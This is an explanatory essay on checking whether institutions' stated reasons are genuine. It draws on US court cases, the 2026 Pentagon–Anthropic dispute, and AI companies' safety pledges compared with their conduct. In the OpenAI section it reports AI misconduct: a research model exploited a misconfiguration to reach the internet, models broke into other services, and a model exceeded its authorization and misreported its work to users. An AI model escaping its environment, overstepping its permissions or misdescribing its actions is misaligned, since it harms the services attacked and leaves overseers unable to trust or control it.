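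At the second step, the employer only has to state a reason and offer some evidence for it, but a specific reason gives the worker something to check. If McDonnell Douglas rejected Green because of the blockade, it should also have rejected white workers who had done something equally disruptive. The Court said that evidence about such workers would be especially relevant. Green lost when his case went back to trial. An answer like "We made a business decision" gives an outsider no way to check it against how the company treated anyone else, so the outsider should ask for a more specific reason.

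The Court changed the first step slightly in June 2025. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had sued the Ohio youth services department after it gave a job she wanted, and then her own, to gay colleagues. Lower courts had required people from majority groups to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, all nine justices rejected that requirement. Courts still use the three steps, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued that they have no basis in the text of the law and that courts find them hard to apply.

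### Would it have happened anyway?

Fred Doyle, a teacher in Mt. Healthy, Ohio, told a local radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then decided not to renew his contract. When he asked why, the board mentioned both the call, which the First Amendment protected, and an obscene gesture he had made at two girls in the cafeteria.

*Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Arlington Heights*, deals with mixed motives. Doyle, a teacher, first had to show that his call to a radio station was a substantial or motivating factor in the school board's decision to let him go. The board then had to show that it would have made the same decision if he had never called. Without this second step, a bad teacher could protect his job by phoning a radio station. Doyle eventually lost because the lower courts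 found that the board would have let him go anyway.

This *same-decision test* shows whether the suspect motive made a difference to the decision. The best evidence is what the institution did in cases where it had the respectable reason but not the suspect one. If the board had kept other teachers who made obscene gestures at pupils, it would have been hard to believe that it would have ended Doyle's contract for the gesture alone.

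An institution can pass the test and still have acted partly on the suspect motive, like the hospital board that had two sufficient reasons. Passing is enough to decide whether Doyle should get his job back, but a teacher wondering whether to phone a radio station next year would also want to know about the school board's hostility.

### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a US citizen. He said the Justice Department had asked for the question because the answers would help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and other states sued because they feared that many immigrant households wouldn't return the form, which could cost those states federal money and seats in Congress.

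Emails and other documents disclosed in the lawsuit show a different order of events. Ross began looking into a citizenship question about a week after he took office in early 2017, and in May he complained that nobody had acted on his request. His staff then asked the Justice Department's immigration office and the Department of Homeland Security to request the question, and both declined. Ross himself then approached the Attorney General. The Justice Department's request arrived in December, and Commerce staff had contributed much of its content. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss a better way of getting the same data, the Justice Department refused to meet.

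In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the government that Ross had the legal power to add the citizenship question and that the evidence in front of him could reasonably have supported it. Roberts also accepted that a new agency head may arrive with a policy in mind and may have unstated reasons besides the stated one. But he and four other justices concluded that the voting-rights explanation was contrived, because nothing suggested that Ross had voting rights in mind when he started, and he adopted that reason late. Roberts wrote that the law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can check them, and that accepting contrived ones "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

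The most damaging part of this evidence is that Ross, in his search for a sponsor, first tried to get the request from immigration and security officials. That is hard to explain if he wanted to help enforce voting rights. His early interest in the question is much easier to explain, since a minister may simply think that a census ought to count citizens.

Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before overturned a decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought a judge who distrusted Ross could pin the facts to a corkboard and connect them with string. His worry is reasonable because an outsider who reads thousands of emails with one theory in mind will probably find something to support it. But the finding rested on what Ross's department did over nine months, not on an ambiguous phrase in one email.

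The Court never said what Ross's real reason was. His opponents believed he wanted to help Republicans, and they pointed to files left by a Republican redistricting expert, who had written that citizenship data would benefit the party. The Court sent the decision back to Ross, who in principle could have tried again with an honest reason. But the forms had to go to the printer, and the administration gave up in July.

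### When the stated reason is false

Disproving a stated reason doesn't prove the critics' alternative. Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, was fired, and his employer said it was for breaking rules. The trial judge didn't believe this, because colleagues who had done the same or worse had been punished less severely. But he thought Hicks's boss might have had a personal grudge against him, and found that Hicks hadn't proved race was the reason. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), five of the nine justices held that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

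Suppose an outsider starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that Hicks lost his job for breaking rules, a 30% chance that it was over a grudge and a 20% chance that it was because of his race. If she then rules out the first explanation, and learns nothing that favours either of the others, the chance of a grudge rises to 60% and the chance of racism to 40%, which is still less likely than not. If she thinks an employer is more likely to lie about racism than about a grudge, she should put the chance of racism higher than 40%.

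The four dissenting justices thought the decision was unfair to workers, who might now have to disprove reasons their employer had never given. They had a point, since the judge, not the employer, had suggested the grudge. But outsiders who only want to know what happened have to consider explanations that neither side has offered.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made it, even if its lawyers have since thought of better ones. The agency can still make the decision again. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so in this case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in 1947. The rule doesn't bind companies, but an outsider can apply a similar one by writing down the first reason a company gives, with the date. Reasons the company adds later may justify the decision, but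 they are weaker evidence of why the company made it.

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) restricts the most obvious method, which is to ask the officials themselves. Lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he set the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, including how much of the evidence he had read. The Supreme Court said he should not have been questioned this way, because officials, like judges, are entitled to keep their thinking private. The Court later allowed an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith, but in 2018 it blocked the challengers from questioning Ross under oath about the census, so they had to rely on documents and testimony from his staff. This may not have hurt their case much, since people readily misreport their own motives.

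### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts considered whether the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given its real reason for labeling Anthropic a security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that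 existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier. Alternatively, he might use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On the 26th, Amodei published the company's refusal. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He also accused Anthropic of hiding its own motive, writing that its "true objective" was a veto over military operations.

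The official justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that Anthropic had become hostile and might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the security explanation appeared to be a pretext. Much of her evidence is of the kinds that *Arlington Heights* lists. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and before that announcement nobody in the Department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic. The Department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote this one himself. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he didn't.

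The explanation changed too. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it couldn't reach a model once the military had installed it, and nobody contradicted this. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. The Department's conduct also fitted its explanation badly. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Lin said in March the Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

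The government also has a serious argument. A military that relies on software needs to know that it will work, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic later fixed the problem. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the second case.

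On the same-decision test, the government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because he threatened the designation two days before Amodei published his refusal, and made it depend on whether Anthropic accepted the terms. Lin gave two main answers. First, the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic could have secretly altered Claude whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the terms wouldn't have spared it the designation. Second, the restrictions had caused no alarm for two years, until the dispute reached the newspapers. The second answer is stronger, but it isn't conclusive. The Department hadn't demanded unrestricted use until the autumn of 2025, so nobody knows how it would have reacted to a quiet refusal.

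A third possibility, of the kind *Hicks* leaves open, is that Hegseth used the designation mainly to pressure Anthropic in the negotiations. That would explain the deadline, the threat to commandeer a product he also called dangerous, and Michael's email. The fear of sabotage would still be a pretext, but the real reason would be Anthropic's refusal, not its criticism. But Hegseth complained in his announcement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. Decision-makers seldom put a suspect motive in writing, so these statements are good evidence that the criticism was one of their motives. They are weaker evidence that the two men would not have acted without it.

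The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contrasted the case with *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, which the government won earlier in 2026. In that case, the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points accompanying a presidential order, and the appeals court found that the president would have issued the order anyway.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that designation by two votes to one. The first law concerns sabotage by "an adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks could count as manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk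 Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after installation, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law depended on what Anthropic did, not why. They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. Still, the two courts differed over the government's motive. Anthropic had also claimed retaliation in Washington, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the contract terms, not Anthropic's speech. But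 the measures before Lin were broader and included the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government's lawyers admitted had no legal basis. A measure that goes so far beyond its stated purpose is easier to recognise as punishment than one that only removes Claude from defence work.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's order blocks the first designation, but the second lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's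 Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A checklist for outsiders

Journalists and members of the public can't order an institution to hand over its emails, but a lot of the evidence in these cases was already public or came out later. Hegseth, for example, announced his decision on social media. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so outsiders should look for evidence that would rule that explanation out.

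| Question | Public evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure reach further than the stated reason requires, or hurt one group most? | The text of the measure; lists of who is affected | Broad rules are simpler to run, and real problems often affect people unevenly |
| Has the institution acted on the suspect motive before? | Past decisions, court rulings, old news reports | New leaders, or a policy it has since dropped |
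| Did the decision come before the reason? | Dated announcements, archived web pages, job adverts, published minutes | People often see a problem first and write it up later |
| Did it skip its own procedures? | Published rules and charters; who signed what | An emergency, or a reorganisation that moved the responsibility |
| Did it treat similar cases differently? | Its decisions about comparable people, products or sites | A difference that outsiders can't see |
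| What did the decision-makers say at the time? | Speeches, posts, interviews, documents from lawsuits or freedom-of-information requests | A careless remark, or one by somebody who had no say |
| Has the reason changed? | Successive press releases, filings and policy documents | It had several reasons, or has corrected a mistake |
| Does it now act as if the reason were true? | Later contracts, spending and appointments | The problem has eased, or acting on it costs too much |
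| Would it have done the same without the suspect motive? | What it did when only the stated reason applied; what similar institutions did | They faced different costs or rules |

People who suspect that their hospital closed its maternity ward to save money could begin with its job adverts. Suppose the hospital stopped advertising for midwives in January, but the board didn't ask for a safety review until March. That would suggest the hospital decided to close the ward first and looked for a reason afterwards, unless it had stopped all recruitment in January because of its deficit. Locals can check by looking at adverts for other departments. If the hospital was still hiring nurses everywhere else, they have good evidence that somebody had decided to run the ward down before the review began. They still wouldn't know that money was the reason, because a manager who was already worried about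 safety might have stopped hiring too. The hospital's treatment of its other wards would help them tell which motive was more likely.

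## Comparing safety promises with later conduct

The court cases all began with a decision that somebody had already challenged. With an AI company, an outsider can start earlier, by recording the company's promises and then watching what it does when keeping them conflicts with its interests. Companies publish most of their promises, so she can collect those without a court order, but she needs to keep good records.

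### Keeping the record

An outsider should copy the exact wording of a promise, with its date and any conditions. "We will not release a dangerous model" and "We aim not to release a dangerous model while our competitors show similar care" could produce the same headline, but the second is much harder to break. Companies edit their web pages, so it helps to save a copy.

Next, she looks for the first time that keeping the promise would put the company at a disadvantage. If a hospital promises during a year of surplus that it will never close a ward, the town can't tell how reliable the promise is until the hospital runs a deficit. She records what the company did when that time came and the reason it gave then.

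Sometimes a company changes the promise before any such occasion arrives. It hasn't broken its word, so the outsider has to judge the change instead. This happened to one of the AI industry's best-known promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to protect a model more strictly if it gained certain abilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In the change log for the October 2024 version, Anthropic described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

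Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that general commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or if all its serious competitors can make that case and Anthropic can't match them. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold.

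The pledge to pause looks different beside other limits that Anthropic had set itself.

| Commitment | First costly occasion | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter protections for models that could help people make biological weapons | May 2025 | Added them, without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold | Caution |
| No training or release without adequate safeguards | None before February 2026 | Replaced the commitment | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |
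| No use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | February 2026 | Kept both limits and lost its Pentagon contract | Claude wasn't reliable enough, and the law hadn't caught up |

Anthropic replaced the commitment that could have harmed its business most, since a company that stops training new models for a year may never catch up. But that same week it kept its limits on military use, at considerable expense, so it doesn't always give way when a commitment becomes harmful to its business.

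The protections of May 2025 are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic's announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes their cost as reasonable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out at the time that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard about a week before having to meet it. The company no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. There is a case for the narrower rule, because it is very hard to protect anything from the people who work on it. But an outsider should always check whether a company weakened a standard shortly before meeting it.

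### Why Anthropic says it changed the policy

Anthropic gave three main reasons in the announcement. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and were now more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, some of the protections that more advanced models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

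In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is much like Ben's reason for voting against a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but said it wanted to prepare for it.

Critics see the change as a retreat. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies used to promise to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh description of Anthropic's new policy, since the company still plans many protections. But Russell is right that the policy allows Anthropic to release a model whose risks it considers high, if it thinks competitors' models make its own contribution to the danger small. The board and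 a separate trust would have to approve such a decision, and Anthropic would have to publish its reasoning.

### Changed situation, changed mind or insincere promise

A company may change a promise because the situation changed, because it learned something that changed its mind, or because it never intended to keep its word. An outsider would expect different evidence for each explanation, so she can check Anthropic's stated reasons one at a time.

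If the situation changed, an outsider should be able to confirm this without relying on the company, and the change should have come after the promise. The political climate meets both conditions, since anyone can compare what governments said about AI safety in 2023 with what they said in early 2026.

If the company changed its mind, there should be signs of this from before the new opinion became convenient. There is fairly good evidence of this kind for Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests. Anthropic added the stricter protections in May 2025 without being sure that they were necessary, nine months before it used that kind of uncertainty to justify rewriting the policy.

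According to the announcement, however, Anthropic recognised when it wrote the original policy that some later protections would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. If that account is accurate, Anthropic promised to stop unless it had protections in place that it didn't expect to achieve alone. Many readers in 2023 would have concluded that it expected to stop, when it was apparently hoping that it wouldn't have to.

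Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answers part of this criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Although the conditions gave fair warning to anyone who read them, people who knew only the headline were too trusting, and Anthropic benefited from their trust in the meantime.

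The best evidence of an insincere promise would be a lack of preparation. A company that never meant to pause has no reason to decide who could order a pause, how long it could afford one, or what it would tell customers. Internal papers from 2023 might show whether Anthropic made such plans. The public evidence is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that the policy was a sham, because Anthropic built expensive filters to comply with it. The October 2024 revision loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter protections, but it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. An outsider could mark every change as stricter or looser and note how soon the old rule would have applied. If the looser changes nearly always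 came just before then, she would have good reason to think that Anthropic made them for convenience.

She also has to keep up with the revisions. Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May 2026, and its change log lists another, version 3.4, on 8 July. The company posts marked-up comparisons for many new versions, so quiet changes are easier to find than in a policy that a company simply overwrites.

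Anthropic has also delayed training a model since it dropped the general pledge. Version 3.0 commits it to wait only if it has a lead over its rivals or they have better safety measures. In its prospectus, Anthropic instead attributed the delay to the risk of theft. Like OpenAI's conduct that year, this shows that a company can be more cautious than its written promises require.

### OpenAI's pauses

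Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Within four months, OpenAI had paused training twice and cancelled a release.

On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, its most advanced model, because Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

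OpenAI then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. OpenAI said that developing and testing more capable models inside the company was becoming riskier, and that it wanted time to improve its monitoring and security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also broken into four other services in July, and that smaller training runs continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety requirements, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

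The next pause came in September, after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, whereas press reports at the time gave 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, so it reacted within days if the later date is right, but took about three weeks to notice the escape or decide that it was serious if the earlier date is right. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

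In late September, OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

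It is hard to tell how much the pauses set OpenAI back. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra before it slowed the work, so outsiders can't calculate that delay. They can make a rough estimate for GPT-6.1, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That suggests a delay of two to seven weeks, plus the wasted work on the cancelled version. Despite the pauses, OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading developers. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195* that the new model matched Anthropic's latest on one broad index of ability and was three points behind on another.

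These events are decent evidence that OpenAI will give up some time and money when its systems go wrong, but much weaker evidence about why. A company that feared a catastrophe would have paused after its agents attacked other companies, but so would one that feared lawsuits or simply wanted its equipment to work. The cancelled release is even harder to interpret. Business customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did, so an ordinary software company might have held it back too.

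OpenAI's decision to slow Astra in early August is more informative, because skill at hacking isn't a defect in the same way. Some customers would pay for it, and Astra hadn't yet attacked anyone. But OpenAI made the decision a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when it had strong reasons to look careful.

An outsider trying to separate these motives would look especially at how the pauses ended. A company worried mainly about its reputation would want to restart as soon as it had improvements to announce, while one worried about an accident would want evidence that the improvements worked. OpenAI let outside evaluators test its systems. The day before it announced that it had resumed training in October, two of them, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities. It would be a good sign if OpenAI had fixed these before it restarted. If it restarted knowing that they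 were still open, its new safeguards were less complete than the announcement implied.

OpenAI's record also shows why a company might prefer to pause without promising to in advance. It can then decide what to stop and when to start again, whereas a promise to pause at a certain threshold would limit that freedom. No company can foresee every situation, so even a sincere one might want to keep that flexibility. But the autumn's pauses don't make up for the weaker pledges, because the public still has to rely on OpenAI to choose to stop next time.

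### Missions in the official papers

Companies also state their purposes in legally required filings. OpenAI, as a non-profit, gives its mission each year in a public tax return. In its filing for 2016, it said it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would openly share its plans. It dropped the sentence about sharing within a few years. In its filing for 2023, it still said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from the need for a financial return. In its filing for 2024, it said only that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

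Critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. But OpenAI had used almost exactly the new wording in its public charter of April 2018, so the change may only have brought the tax return into line with the charter. An outsider who compared only the tax returns would date the new wording six years too late.

The missing phrase about money is better evidence of a real change, because it fits what OpenAI was doing. Since 2019 it had run its business through a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled, with a cap on what investors could earn. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave them ordinary shares. It would have been odd to keep telling the tax authorities that it did not need a financial return while raising billions from investors who expected one. OpenAI has replied that it needs the money for its mission because advanced AI is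 enormously expensive to build. That may be true, and if so, its situation changed and the original promise was not insincere. But the phrase had been the part of the mission that outsiders could check most easily.

Anthropic doesn't file such returns, because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It must include that purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 certificate, in which the company undertakes to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later certificates, up to 2024, replace this with "the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording may reflect more concern about long-term dangers, or a lawyer may have changed it only to simplify the text.

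Neither version would be much help in showing that Anthropic had broken its word. The company could build the most powerful model in the world or stop building models for a year, and call either choice responsible. Directors may have to take mission statements into account, but the statements are poor evidence of how a company will behave when safety and money conflict.

### Scoring many companies at once

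Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare promises with conduct more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed scoring guide based on eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, such as protecting their models' weights from theft. They then used it to score the public disclosures of 16 companies, including Google and Meta. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average was 52% in the first version of the study and 54% in the version they published later.

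The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and most of the companies scored zero. The study measures disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never discusses would get the same score as a company with none. Companies also have good reasons to withhold security details that could help thieves. A low score therefore shows that the public can't verify the promise, which is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the company broke it.

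The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has a broader scope. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged their grades.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
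|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

All four companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute also found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match those companies' commercial behaviour or their positions on new laws.

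The institute accepts that its grades depend on assuming companies' official reports are true, and that it often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. The reviewers aren't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. An outsider who distrusts the grades can still use the evidence behind them, which the institute publishes for each company.

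That evidence is mixed for Google and Meta. Google DeepMind extended its safety policy to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company, but the reviewers couldn't tell who, apart from its executives, could stop a release. Meta published a fuller policy and rose from sixth place to fourth. Its written policy on whistleblowing is reasonable, but the reviewers thought Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Outsiders can directly compare this promise with what the company did.

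Google also made a promise that lasted for years. In June 2018, after staff protested over a Pentagon project, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The second reason makes the sacrifice less impressive, because Google might not have won anyway. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons, saying that democracies should lead in AI in a more dangerous world. The world had arguably become more dangerous since 2018, but the market for military AI had also grown, so either change could explain the decision.

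Meta made a similar change in November 2024. The terms of its Llama models had barred military use, but Meta now allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use them, saying this would help national security. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Llama without permission. The old rule had therefore restrained only those who respected it, which is a fair reason to reconsider it, whatever Meta hoped to gain from the change.

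### Lists of broken promises

Campaigners often collect contradictions between a company's words and its actions. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, does this in *Artificial Guarantees* under the headings "What They Say" and "What They Do". Such lists are useful for finding leads, but their compilers look for failures, so the lists may not show what share of its promises a company broke. Breaking 20 promises out of 25 would be much more damning than breaking 20 out of 300.

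Some of ControlAI's entries aren't promises. Three of the five about OpenAI compare Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder statements, and the list prints one of these pairs twice. Altman may well have changed his message to suit his audience, but his original remark described a danger and didn't commit him to doing anything about it. Counting these entries as three broken promises would also mean counting the same remark three times.

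Other entries leave out too much. ControlAI contrasts Anthropic's calls for testing and auditing with its lobbying against a Californian proposal to require them. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for large changes to a California safety bill, and critics reasonably objected that these would have weakened it. But after legislators made some of the changes, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. A critic who wanted to know whether Anthropic's objections were sincere would have to check which clauses it wanted to remove and whether it supported the bill once they were gone.

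ControlAI also attributes to Anthropic a statement that it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities", and contrasts this with a model Anthropic released in 2024 and advertised as better than its competitors'. This would be the most serious charge on the list if Anthropic had promised it in those words. In a March 2023 essay, the company made a weaker statement, that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't *wish* to speed up progress. Anthropic may have given firmer assurances elsewhere, in which case the list should quote and date them. Even the weaker statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later conduct, since it has released some of the most capable models in the world. Its usual defence is that it has to be at the frontier to do useful safety research and influence the rest of the industry. That argument is hard to test,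 and it would justify almost any release.

Critics who count only broken promises also give companies a reason to be vague. Mistral has no published safety policy, so nobody can accuse it of abandoning one, while Anthropic has faced years of criticism over its unusually detailed policy. The Future of Life Institute avoids this mistake by giving low grades to companies that have no policy.

A company can run as little risk of breaking a conditional promise as a vague one. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all expressed support for a pause, but according to the institute, only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Those conditions may never be met, in which case the companies would never have to act. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains some promises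 that the company will have to act on. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, so outsiders can check whether each report appears on time. It has also published a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic says that it will grade its progress on them openly and try not to lower them just because it can't meet them. If it does lower one, an outsider can ask why and compare the new wording with the old.

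## Whether an AI system can report its own motives

Anyone can ask Claude why it supports human oversight of AI, or ask ChatGPT about its own behaviour, and get a clear, thoughtful answer within seconds. A company can only explain itself by asking its staff and reading its minutes, so a model's answer might look like better evidence because it seems to come directly from the agent. Its value as evidence depends on what a model's motive could be and whether that motive influences what the model writes about it.

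### What could count as a model's motive

Suppose a travel agency lets a language model book hotels. Over thousands of bookings, the model nearly always picks a quiet hotel over a cheaper, noisier one. In one sense, this pattern is enough for the model to have a motive. It has a stable preference for quiet hotels, and anyone with the booking records can measure how strong it is.

The records don't show what produces the choices, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out. A language model processes text in a series of steps called *layers*, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. If some pattern in the activations represents noise, and altering it makes the model book louder hotels, then researchers have found an internal state that drives the choice, which is the closest match to a motive in the strict sense.

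People also explain a model's behaviour by its character. Developers train chat models to act like a particular kind of assistant, such as an honest and considerate one. Someone who says the model picked the quiet hotel because it cares about the customer's sleep may only mean that a considerate assistant would have picked it. This can be a good way to predict what a model will do, but training doesn't always produce the character the developer intended.

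None of these senses requires the model to be conscious. A chess program prefers keeping its queen to losing it, whether or not it feels anything. An outsider can therefore ask about a model's motives without first deciding whether it has experiences.

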